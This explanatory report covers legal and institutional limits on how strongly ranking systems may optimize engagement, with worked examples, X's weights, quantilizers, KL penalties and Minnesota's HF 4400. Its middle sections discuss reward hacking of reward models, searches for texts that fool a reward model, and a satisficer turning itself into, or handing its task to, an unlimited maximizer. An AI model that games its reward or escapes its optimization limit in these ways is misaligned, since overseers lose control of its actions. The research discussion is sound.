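# Institutional Limits on How Strongly AI Systems May Optimize Social Metrics

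## What it means to limit how hard a system optimizes

Many automated systems work by raising a number. A social media feed orders posts so that people read, reply and stay longer. A delivery platform assigns routes so that more parcels arrive on time, and an insurer's software sorts claims so that staff close more of them in a day. Institutional limits on optimization are rules and practices that restrict how hard such a system may optimize its number. They may come from a law, a regulator's order, a union agreement or a company's own policy. The more familiar reform replaces the number with a better one but doesn't restrict how hard the system optimizes it.

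A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the target, which is the outcome people actually want. For example, on-time deliveries can be a proxy for satisfied customers, and closed claims for correctly decided claims. On social media the usual proxy is engagement, meaning what users do on a service, such as clicking, liking, sharing, commenting and watching.

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why companies chose to optimize for engagement. A company may want advertising revenue, or satisfied users who will still be on the platform in a year, but neither goal helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement gives feedback on every post. It also suits the business because, according to another essay from the Institute, companies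 tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits as measures of attention they can sell to advertisers. Engagement can therefore be a fairly good proxy for what the company wants but a rather poor one for what users want.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes the proxy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a 1975 conference in Sydney that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was thinking of the monetary measures that central banks had chosen to guide policy. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he calls the remark a throwaway line.

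The throwaway line covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four:

- Regressional: every imperfect measure contains some error, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: very high scores turn up in unusual conditions, where the old link between proxy and target may no longer hold.
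- Causal: stepping in to raise the proxy cuts or bypasses whatever connected it to the target, as when a teacher improves the class's marks by rewriting them.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, learn what the proxy is and work on it.

The adversarial kind is common in social media feeds. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer as saying that Fox News staff deliberately posted divisive material because it drew comments.

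The damage depends on how strongly a system optimizes the proxy, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, but the four variants behave differently as optimization gets stronger. For the regressional variant, suppose that the true quality of posts and the error in measuring it both follow bell curves of the same width. A post that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only one point above average in quality. Selecting for higher scores still improves quality, but by less than the scores rise. The other variants don't guarantee any improvement. In the causal variant, extreme interventions can achieve less than moderate ones, and optimizing further can do harm. The argument for limiting how hard a system optimizes rests mostly on cases like these.

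### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. The large platforms all use roughly the same recipe. The system first narrows an enormous pool of posts to perhaps a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a ranking weight, which is the number that sets how much a predicted action counts in an item's score. It adds up the results and sorts the posts from the highest score to the lowest. With P for probability:

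score = (weight of a like × P(like)) + (weight of a reply × P(reply)) + (weight of a share × P(share)) + …

Some platforms call this formula the value model, a term also used in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). The probabilities come from data, but the company chooses the weights, and for years outsiders could only guess at them. When Twitter, now X, published its formula in 2023, Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that no major platform had done so before.

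X published a much fuller set of working weights on 13 August 2026. These are some of them, as listed by Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"):

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

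The weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, not a count of what other people have done. The last row therefore doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, a misreading that spread quickly and that X's developers added a note to correct the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so with a modest weight it would hardly change the score.

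None of these figures is fixed. Peter Mick, who follows the releases of X's public code, lists four changes to the "not interested" weight between August and early December 2026. His *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that this weight was −55.72 by then and that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708.

### One example, two remedies

Suppose a feed scores posts only on likes and replies, with weights of 1 and 10. (X's August weights had the same ratio; every other number here is invented.) Two posts could appear at the top of one user's feed. The first is a friend's holiday photos, with a 30% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so its score is 1 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.50. The second is a stranger's taunt about politics, with a 5% chance of a like and a 9% chance of an angry reply. Its score is 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.09 = 0.95, so the feed puts the taunt first.

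Now suppose that someone asks the user the next day whether they are glad to have seen the post that came first. The chance that they say yes is 70% for the photos and 20% for the taunt. The feed predicted the replies correctly and did not malfunction, yet it chose the taunt, which the user will probably regret seeing.

Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared posts from the accounts each user follows with the "For You" feed that X's ranking assembles. X was more likely to amplify posts at odds with the user's values than posts in line with them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). An earlier study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that engagement ranking selected for them. Nikita Bier,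 formerly X's head of product, wrote that the reply predictor in X's ranking formula was the largest source of ragebait, in a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

One remedy is to choose a different target. The platform decides that the feed ought to leave people glad, builds a new proxy for that (a prediction of how users would answer the next-day question, say) and ranks by it at full strength. The other remedy is to keep the engagement score and pursue it less strongly. The feed might put the highest-scoring post first in half of all sessions and simply show the newest post first in the rest. If either post is equally likely to be the newer one, the arithmetic comes out like this:

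| Rule for the top position | How often the taunt comes first | Average engagement score | Chance that the user is glad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest engagement score | 100% | 0.95 | 20% |
| Highest score half the time, newest post otherwise | 75% | 0.84 | 32.5% |
| Always the newest post | 50% | 0.73 | 45% |
| Always the highest predicted gladness | 0% | 0.50 | 70% |

The first three rows differ only in optimization strength, which is how far a system's choices are pushed from an ordinary baseline toward the highest proxy score. The baseline distribution is how likely each choice would be without that optimization; here, every post is equally likely. Researchers use the term "mild optimization" for designs that deliberately stop short of the highest proxy score. The best-known such design is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a baseline set of options.

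Even a baseline such as newest-first order is a choice. Narayanan notes that it is a simple algorithm and that it tends to give more reach to those who already have it.

The bottom row is plainly the best on these numbers, and anyone who can predict gladness accurately should probably rank by it. That would change the feed drastically. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's feeds by the values they wanted to see there, and the new order had no correlation with the engagement order. But predicted gladness is another proxy, and the feed would now optimize it as hard as it can. The study of political tweets also explored ranking by users' stated preferences. Angry and partisan content fell, as did hostility toward the other side, but the researchers warned that such a feed might reinforce echo chambers.

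Bier's fix could move the problem to posts from friends. He wrote in August 2026 that X had recently multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for those posts. In the example, the holiday photos would then score 0.30 + 15 × 0.20 = 3.30, well ahead of the taunt. But if a friend had written the taunt, it would score 0.05 + 15 × 0.90 = 13.55. Bier says the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's reporter doubts this based on his own feed. Facebook had a similar experience. In 2018 it gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, then found that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the high weight on comments. Narayanan thinks it quite possible that this second change also backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but the leaked documents he worked from are not enough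 to tell.

Better measurement would help only up to a point. Platforms test a change by giving it temporarily to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. A short test detects users who leave after a bad evening, but tends to miss those who decide after six months that the app has done them no good, because the company has made many other changes by then. Harm to an election is even harder to detect because it affects users in both groups, as well as people who have never opened the app.

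Limiting strength requires less knowledge, because nobody has to define or predict gladness. In the example, the half-and-half rule raises the user's chance of being glad from 20% to 32.5% while lowering the engagement score by about an eighth. Limiting strength is also legally attractive, at least in the United States. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* that most laws against amplifying particular kinds of speech are unlikely to survive the First Amendment. She is more hopeful about rules that apply regardless of what a post says, such as "circuit breakers" that use numerical limits to slow the spread of any post.

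Weakening a ranking also reduces the good it does. This isn't apparent in the two-post example, where the proxy puts the posts in the wrong order and any weakening helps. If the feed also contains a third post, a shop's repeated advertisement that almost nobody likes, answers or is glad to see, full-strength ranking always puts it last, while newest-first order puts it at the top a third of the time. Real feeds contain a lot of such material and far more posts than anyone can read. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. How far to weaken a ranking therefore depends on how good the proxy is across all the available posts, which is seldom known in advance.

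Some rules both change the proxy and limit how hard the system optimizes it. One example is a rule requiring a non-personalized feed, whose order does not depend on profiling the user, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. Such a feed may still rank by overall popularity, which is a different proxy from one user's predicted engagement. It also optimizes less strongly, because the system can no longer find the provocation that a particular user cannot ignore. X voluntarily does both when it spaces out posts. It cuts the score of each further post by the same author, by half at first and never to less than a quarter, and a separate program then rearranges neighbouring posts that are too alike. Antipov describes this as sacrificing a little of the ranking score for variety. Users may well want variety, so this is partly a new target, but the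 resulting feed also stops short of the highest score.

A ban on a single signal is harder to classify. If the feed in the example may no longer count replies, the photos score 0.30 and the taunt scores 0.05, so the photos go first. The ban removes one thing to maximize without specifying a replacement, and the feed can still optimize for likes without limit.

### Six points at which an institution can act

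The body that imposes a limit may be a legislature, a regulator, a court, a union or the company's own management. It has six places to apply one:

- The objective: it can forbid a system to maximize a given quantity, or cap the weight that the quantity carries.
- The personal data that ranking may use: it can require a feed that works without profiling, or give users the right to switch to one.
- The amount of use: it can set a usage ceiling, such as a number of hours per day or notifications per night, and leave the ranking itself alone.
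- The speed of change: it can make a company wait and observe what one set of weights does to people before moving to the next.
- The level of the required target: it can limit the score that an algorithm demands of workers, such as parcels per hour, which workplaces call a target although it is strictly a level of the proxy.
- The final decision: it can adopt a human-judgment carve-out, a rule that reserves a class of decisions for a person, whatever the system recommends.

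## When stopping short of the maximum helps, and when it fails

In the two-post feed, ranking less strongly helped because engagement put the posts in the wrong order. When the feed also included a shop's advertisement, ranking less strongly did some harm as well. Researchers in AI safety and economics have worked out more generally when it helps to stop short of the highest score, and most of their results share one set-up. A system chooses among options and has a proxy score for each. The score misses some harm, and nobody knows which options cause it. A system that always picks the top-scoring option may therefore pick a harmful one every time.

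### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. She was thinking of powerful systems whose goals leave something out. The example in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, is a program that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer chooses in four steps:

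1. Start from a baseline distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take.
2. Sort those actions by expected proxy score.
3. Keep the top fraction q, counted by baseline probability.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

With q = 1 this just reproduces the baseline. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer turns into a maximizer.

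The third step discards everything except a share q of the baseline, so the probability of each remaining action grows by a factor of 1/q at most. Write D(a) for the baseline probability of action a, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for its hidden cost, which is never negative. The guarantee then takes one line:

expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the baseline

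Suppose a feed picks its top post from 1,000 posts, all equally likely in the baseline. One is a false rumour that has the highest engagement score and would do 1,000 units of harm, and the rest are harmless. A random pick does 1 unit of harm on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts and does 10 units on average, while a maximizer always shows the rumour and does 1,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a big heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked each apple.

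Taylor also proved that no other rule can do better under the same limit on expected harm. If a rule makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does, its expected harm could exceed the limit, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Among the rules that keep every action within this 1/q ratio, the quantilizer gets the highest proxy score because it makes the top-scoring actions as likely as the ratio allows.

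The same argument counts against some natural compromises. Many methods add a bonus for ordinary behaviour to the proxy score and then choose the action with the highest total. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that such a method can still settle on a single action, and then its losses have no limit. A feed that adds points for recent posts but always shows the post with the highest total has this problem.

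A guarantee of at most ten times the baseline's ordinary harm is reassuring only if that ordinary harm is tiny. It therefore provides very little reassurance when the baseline is today's engagement-ranked feed.

Taylor's guarantee also assumes that the proxy may overrate an action but doesn't underrate it, and Carey extends it to cases where the underrating has a known limit. If the unmeasured effects can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, the guarantee disappears. The baseline may look harmless on average only because a few enormous hidden benefits offset its hidden harms, and the quantilizer may drop the benefits and keep the harms. In that case, only copying the baseline carries any guarantee. If the hidden harm has a known limit but the hidden benefit has none, either full optimization or plain copying gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

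Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games, each with a flawed proxy. A car between two hills scored points for being far to the right rather than reaching the finish. A hopping robot scored points for leaning forward rather than moving forward. In video pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from recorded human play.

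In all three games the full optimizer earned a high proxy score but a poor true score, and the quantilizers earned better true scores. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The best results came from the hopping game, even though the guarantee applied only in pinball. Carey's quantilizers were approximations that learned from a limited number of recordings, which may explain some of the gap between theory and results.

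### Many choices in a row

The guarantee covers a single choice, but a feed algorithm makes thousands a day. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the harms of separate choices simply add up, the total still stays within 1/q times the baseline total, but the guarantee weakens when harm depends on a combination of choices.

Suppose one post in ten is an angry political post, and that seeing one does no harm but seeing five in a row does. If posts appear in random order, about one session in 100,000 opens with five angry posts. If the angry posts are the top tenth by engagement and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses the post for each position separately, every session opens with five angry posts. The quantilizer makes an angry post ten times as likely at each position, so it makes five in a row 10^5 = 100,000 times as likely. Over T choices, the factor can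 reach (1/q)^T.

A designer can instead apply the quantilizer to the whole sequence, ranking every possible run of five posts and picking from the top tenth of runs. The tenfold limit then holds for the whole session. But a factor of ten spread evenly over five choices is only a factor of about 1.58 for each, equivalent to picking each post from the top 63%. A limit on strength therefore needs a specified period, and a long period leaves very little optimization for any one choice.

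### KL budgets and rare, extreme errors

AI developers commonly use a different limit, based on KL divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model, which is software that predicts how people would rate an answer. They then train a language model to raise its predicted rating, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. KL divergence measures how far it has moved. If P is the new distribution of choices and D the baseline, then

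KL = Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/D(a))

For each choice a, the ratio P(a)/D(a) is how many times as likely the choice is under the system's distribution P as under D. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the choices the system makes. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

A simple way to optimize is to draw n candidates from the baseline and keep the one with the highest score. To find its KL divergence, convert the scores to percentiles, so that every value x between 0 and 1 is equally likely in the baseline. The best of n candidates then has density n × x^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

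KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Average percentile of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99 |

A quantilizer's divergence is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats for q = 0.1. Picking the best of n draws gives a similar guarantee. Each draw has the baseline chance of producing a given option, so the winner is at most n times as likely to be that option as a single draw is. Expected hidden harm therefore can't exceed n times the baseline level. A rule that limits the number of candidates gives the same protection, provided the candidates come from the baseline.

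A KL budget alone gives no such protection, because it limits an average. If a system raises an option's frequency from one in a million in the baseline to one in a thousand, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats, roughly a thirtieth of the divergence from picking the better of two candidates. But the expected harm from that option rises a thousandfold. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise it at most tenfold.

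*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that how badly stopping short of the maximum can fail depends on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how fast very high scores become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In a light-tailed one, such as a bell curve, it falls at least exponentially.

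The proof builds a policy that raises the chance of scoring above some high threshold t to 1/t and otherwise behaves like the baseline. These rare scores are each at least t, so they add about one point or more to the average. The policy's divergence from the baseline is roughly (1/t) × log(1/p), where p is the baseline's chance of exceeding t. The next table gives more exact values for two example distributions.

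| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL if the baseline chance is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the baseline chance is e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

As the threshold rises, the divergence from the baseline needed to gain the extra point shrinks toward zero with the heavy tail but stays at about one nat with the light tail. So when the proxy has a heavy tail, some policy can raise the average proxy score by any amount while staying arbitrarily close to the baseline. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy and true value is light-tailed, that policy is practically no better than the baseline.

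Kwa and colleagues expect poor results from a fixed cap on KL divergence, although the theorem doesn't prove that training will find such a policy. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the exploit is. Once the score is large, the system can raise it most efficiently within the cap by lowering the quality of ordinary answers and using the divergence this frees up for more extreme exploits.

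A quantilizer keeps its cost guarantee under heavy-tailed errors, but it can stop doing any good. Suppose that half of all posts are good. The proxy gives a good post 1 point and a bad one 0, except that bots add 10 points to one post in a hundred, good or bad alike:

| Posts the feed picks from | Share that are good |
|---|---|
| All posts | 50% |
| Top 50.5% | 99% |
| Top 10% | 95% |
| Top 2% | 75% |
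| Top 1% | 50% |

Moderate selection works very well here, but the strictest selection is no better than none. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that when errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and unrelated to quality, raising the threshold for an acceptable score eventually brings average quality back to the baseline.

In a 2024 paper on Goodhart's law, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang studied how the correlation between a measure and a goal changes as selection gets stricter. They too found that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. The bots in the table produce the weak kind. They would produce the strong kind if they promoted only bad posts, because the top 1% would then contain no good posts.

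In theory, if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit. This can fail when errors are related to true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only items of middling quality have errors. The highest scores then go to middling items, and optimizing further no longer finds anything better.

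Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked like bell curves. Then they searched for texts that would fool the larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. A policy that produced the best of these in 1% of its answers would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, as much as picking the best of about 1.7 million candidates. It would raise the average score by only about 0.02. So these models seem to be light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues think errors in such models are probably still related to quality, which would explain why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under strong optimization.

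Capping the score also removes the heavy tail. A ranking formula made of predicted probabilities is already capped, because no probability exceeds one, but a raw count of views or shares has no upper limit. However, a cap can distort the goal. For example, capping a trading program's rewards removes its incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. A cap also doesn't limit the hidden harm, so the rumour in the first example would do the same damage whatever its maximum score.

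### Two results from economics

Economists reached similar advice decades earlier. In 1967 William Brainard studied a policymaker who doesn't know exactly how strongly a policy will work. Suppose that each unit of policy moves the economy by b on average, with a standard deviation of s, and that the policymaker wants to move it by G and minimize the expected squared miss. The best policy is

P = (G/b) / (1 + (s/b)²)

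Without uncertainty, the best policy is G/b, and any uncertainty about the effect makes it smaller. For example, take G = 10, b = 1 and s = 0.5. A policy of 10 units would hit the target on average, with an expected squared miss of 25. The best policy is 8 units, with an expected squared miss of 20. It falls short by 2 on average, but its results vary less.

Uncertainty about the rest of the economy does not change the best policy unless it is correlated with uncertainty about the policy's effect, in which case the best policy may even be stronger than G/b. Brainard's result also assumes that overshooting and undershooting the target are equally bad. A platform that raises a ranking weight to fix an urgent problem may reasonably think that doing too little is worse.

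In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked how strongly an employer should reward a measurable task when the same worker also has an unmeasurable one. For example, a delivery company measures how fast a driver works but not how carefully the driver handles parcels. The driver takes some care without any bonus. A bonus for speed makes the driver work faster, but each extra unit of effort on speed reduces effort on care by h units.

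Let one unit of speed be worth 1 to the company and one unit of care be worth v. Let R stand for the random variation in measured speed multiplied by how much the driver dislikes uncertain pay. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, the best bonus per unit of speed is

bonus = (1 − h × v) / (1 + R × (1 − h²))

With h = 0.5 and R = 1, the best bonus is 0.57 if care is worthless. It falls to 0.29 if care is worth as much as speed, and to zero if care is worth twice as much, because the care lost is then worth as much as the speed gained. If care is worth more than that, the company would do better to pay the driver to slow down. When one kind of effort makes the other easier, h is negative and the bonus should be larger.

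A weak incentive works in Holmström and Milgrom's model because the driver takes some care without being paid for it, a factor the quantilizer leaves out. Ranking software does not do this by default, so any protection for unmeasured things has to come from the baseline people choose for it.

### Could a limited system build an unlimited one?

A limit on one system may achieve little if that system can hand its task to another one without the limit. Stuart Armstrong made this objection to satisficers, which are systems that accept any option above some threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a maximizer always does at least as well on the score as a satisficer would. In symbols, with E for expected value and U for the score:

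E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

For a system that can rewrite its own code, turning into a maximizer may therefore be the simplest way to reach the threshold.

A reader's comment under the post gives an example. Sally, a satisficer whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses she gets 10. Sally will accept the 9 because it meets her threshold, so her expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can meet her own threshold only by becoming a maximizer.

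Other readers replied that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, but it is equally indifferent to staying as it is. Another reply was to build the satisfaction into the score, so that further paperclips add nothing to it. Armstrong answered that this makes the agent a maximizer with a bounded score. *Mild optimization*, a wiki entry, explains that such an agent can still go to extremes. If a system scores 1 for painting at least one car pink and 0 otherwise, a 99.99% chance of success is still better than a 99.9% chance, so it may keep using resources to make sure.

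A quantilizer is less open to the objection because its limit applies to every action, including handing the task over. MIRI argues that a quantilizer won't delegate to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre in the baseline. Suppose people in the baseline hand a task to an unlimited optimizer once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will then do so at most once in 100. But if people do it one time in 20, the same quantilizer may do it every time. *Mild optimization* therefore calls quantilizing only incremental progress, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses for power-seeking.

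The objection is practical for companies because they routinely delegate tasks. A platform that has to optimize its feed less strongly could use a full-strength optimizer for notifications instead. A limit on one component therefore needs some rule about the components next to it.

### Finding the stopping point

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) listed as an open problem how a quantilizer could set its own threshold. The guarantee gives an answer if someone knows how much harm the baseline hides. Let k be the average amount by which the proxy overrates the baseline's options. In the simplest case in Carey's analysis, where the proxy never underrates anything,

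true value ≥ average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q

Suppose that proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that the top fraction q averages 100 − 50q. The guarantee is then highest at q = √(k/50). With k = 1, picking from the top 14% is best and guarantees a true value of 86, compared with 49 for the baseline. With k = 10, picking from the top 45% is best and guarantees 55, compared with 40 for the baseline. Once k reaches 50, any optimization lowers the guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and a real system would usually do better.

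Usually nobody knows k, so the alternative is to increase strength gradually and measure the target itself. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for methods such as picking the best of n, true value either moves in one direction as strength grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the place to stop is the peak. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak using examples with both proxy and true scores.

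True value can also fall first and improve later, in which case a cautious trial would stop too soon. A single turning point requires a fairly simple relation between proxy and target. If middling and extreme scores both indicate good options but the scores between them indicate bad ones, true value can change direction more than once.

A designer can also keep the number of candidates fixed and make the final choice partly random. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With scores of 1, 2 and 3, it picks the top candidate 67% of the time at λ = 1 and more than 99% of the time at λ = 5. Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning such settings gave better results than ordinary best-of-n in their experiments with language models.

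A test on robots was less encouraging. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into movements. As the number of candidate actions grew, the system more often picked actions with over-optimistic scores. With the number fixed at 75, the researchers compared several degrees of softness with the ordinary rule of choosing the highest-scoring action, on 60 cases with ten repetitions each. Softer selection helped modestly, but no single setting was best on both performance measures under every type of error.

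Trials can also end before the worst problems begin. According to *Embedded Agency*, the four variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, with the adversarial kind last. People who plan to exploit a proxy also have good reason to wait until the test is over. A platform that tests a new ranking weight for two weeks may therefore choose a level that is safe only until users learn to exploit it.

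Stopping early also gives up useful work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of highly capable AI, rejects quantilizers and similar limits because they restrict all of a system's planning, good and bad alike, which it expects would significantly reduce performance. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* adds that finding an option in the top 1% takes about 100 draws from the baseline and brings only a modest gain, so a developer might do better to spend the money on a larger model. Training a quantilizer directly would avoid the repeated draws, but how to do that is an open problem, according to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

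These objections come from developers, who can choose among many safety methods and have to compete with each other. A law binds all competitors, so it removes part of the problem, but users would still lose whatever good the stronger system did for them.

### What a regulator has to know

Every one of these results depends on facts that a regulator would have to find out. They fall under a baseline, a strength that someone can measure, and some knowledge of how the proxy's errors are distributed:

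| Approach | Baseline | Strength to limit | Knowledge about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A mix of choices with little average harm | How many times more likely any option may become, and over what period | How far the proxy can underrate an option; for setting q, also how much it overrates the baseline |
| KL budget | The same | The average logarithm of that increase | Whether errors have light tails and are unrelated to quality |
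| Weak incentives (Holmström and Milgrom) | What people do without the bonus | The size of the bonus | How much unmeasured work the bonus displaces, and what that work is worth |
| Cautious policy (Brainard) | No change of policy | The size of the change | The average effect of the change and how much it varies |
| Search for the turning point | The system before optimization | Any setting that can go up in steps | Direct measurements of the target at each step |

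The quantilizer requires the least knowledge about errors, since nobody has to find the harmful options, but it requires the most confidence in the baseline. The baseline could be the pace that a delivery platform's drivers kept before there was a target, or the decisions that an insurer's staff made without the software. Either could be harmful, so a regulator would have to check the baseline before allowing any multiple of it.

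Error tails are harder to check. A random sample will almost never include an error that occurs once in a million decisions, so the auditor should look mainly at the highest-scoring items. In the bot example, a random sample of 100 posts would contain about one promoted post, whereas every post in the top 1% is promoted.

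## Rules on what a ranking system may maximize

The most direct way to limit a ranking system is to forbid it to maximize a particular quantity. In 2024 Minnesota's legislature considered a bill, HF 4400, that would have banned maximizing engagement. Ravi Iyer, a former research manager at Facebook, helped design the bill, which drew on a report by the state's attorney general about technology and young people. The legislature passed an act with the bill's name but left out the ban.

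### The ranking rules in HF 4400

As it stood in March 2024, HF 4400, the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024), covered social media platforms that did business in the state and had more than 10,000 monthly active users. It set these rules for ranking:

- Users must be able to mark any piece of content, within two clicks, as high or low quality and as matching their preferences or not.
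- The ranking must favour content that "a varied set of account holders" rates as high quality and that complies with the user's expressed preferences.
- The ranking must not promote content unrelated to those preferences in order to maximize the user's engagement, which the bill defines as any use of the platform.

An expressed preference has to be freely given, considered, specific and unambiguous. A platform can't infer one from the time a user spends on a post. It can't use comments, reshares or similar actions either, because people also respond in these ways to posts they think are poor. The definition doesn't mention likes, so a platform could argue that a like counts as an expressed preference.

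In the earlier example, a feed put a stranger's political taunt above a friend's holiday photos because the user was likely to reply to it. Under HF 4400, the feed could not treat past replies as a request for more taunts, so promoting the taunt to win another reply would be illegal if the user had never asked for politics. If the user had asked for political posts, the taunt would be related to an expressed preference and the ban would not apply. The feed might also be allowed to promote the taunt even if other users rated it poorly, since the bill requires platforms to promote well-rated content but doesn't forbid them to promote other content.

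To enforce the ban, the attorney general would also have to show that the platform promoted a post "in order to" maximize engagement, but most ranking changes have several purposes.

The bill would mainly have replaced one proxy with another. It would have removed engagement from part of the objective and required platforms to optimize for ratings and stated preferences instead, with no limit on how strongly. People can manipulate ratings too, for example by organizing to mark an opponent's posts as low quality. The bill's requirement that raters' accounts vary in behaviour and history would have offered some protection.

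### Whom the daily limits would bind

HF 4400 also limited how much any one account could interact with other users in a day. The limits covered invitations, messages, comments, likes, reshares and the distribution of posts. New accounts, including any created within the past 30 days, were limited to the median for all accounts. The limit for everyone was two standard deviations above the median, though platforms could let an account exceed it if they reduced that account's effect on other users. Contact that the other person had clearly started and welcomed didn't count toward the limits.

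Activity on social media is usually very uneven, and this matters a great deal for a limit based on the standard deviation. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts (all the numbers are invented):

| Comments per day | Number of accounts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 600 |
| 5 | 300 |
| 20 | 90 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 1 |

The median is 1 and the standard deviation is about 158, so the general limit is 1 + 2 × 158 = 317 comments a day. The next table compares this limit with some alternatives.

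| Rule | Limit | Accounts above it |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the rule for new accounts) | 1 | 400 |
| Median plus two standard deviations | 317 | 1 |
| The same, calculated without the busiest account | 22 | 10 |
| 99th percentile | 20 | 10 |

If comment counts followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of accounts would exceed the general limit. Only one in a thousand does, because the busiest account produces nearly all of the standard deviation. If that account doubled its output to 10,000 comments, the limit would also double, to about 633. The nine accounts that post 100 comments a day are well within the limit only because the busiest account posts far more. A limit at the 99th percentile wouldn't depend on how much the busiest account posts.

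The general limit would still cut the platform's total from 9,800 comments to about 5,100 by holding the busiest account to 317. The rule for new accounts is much stricter. If newcomers behave like everyone else, it would restrict 40% of them, and someone who would have written five comments would be allowed only one. On a platform where more than half of all accounts write nothing on a given day, the median is zero, so newcomers couldn't comment at all.

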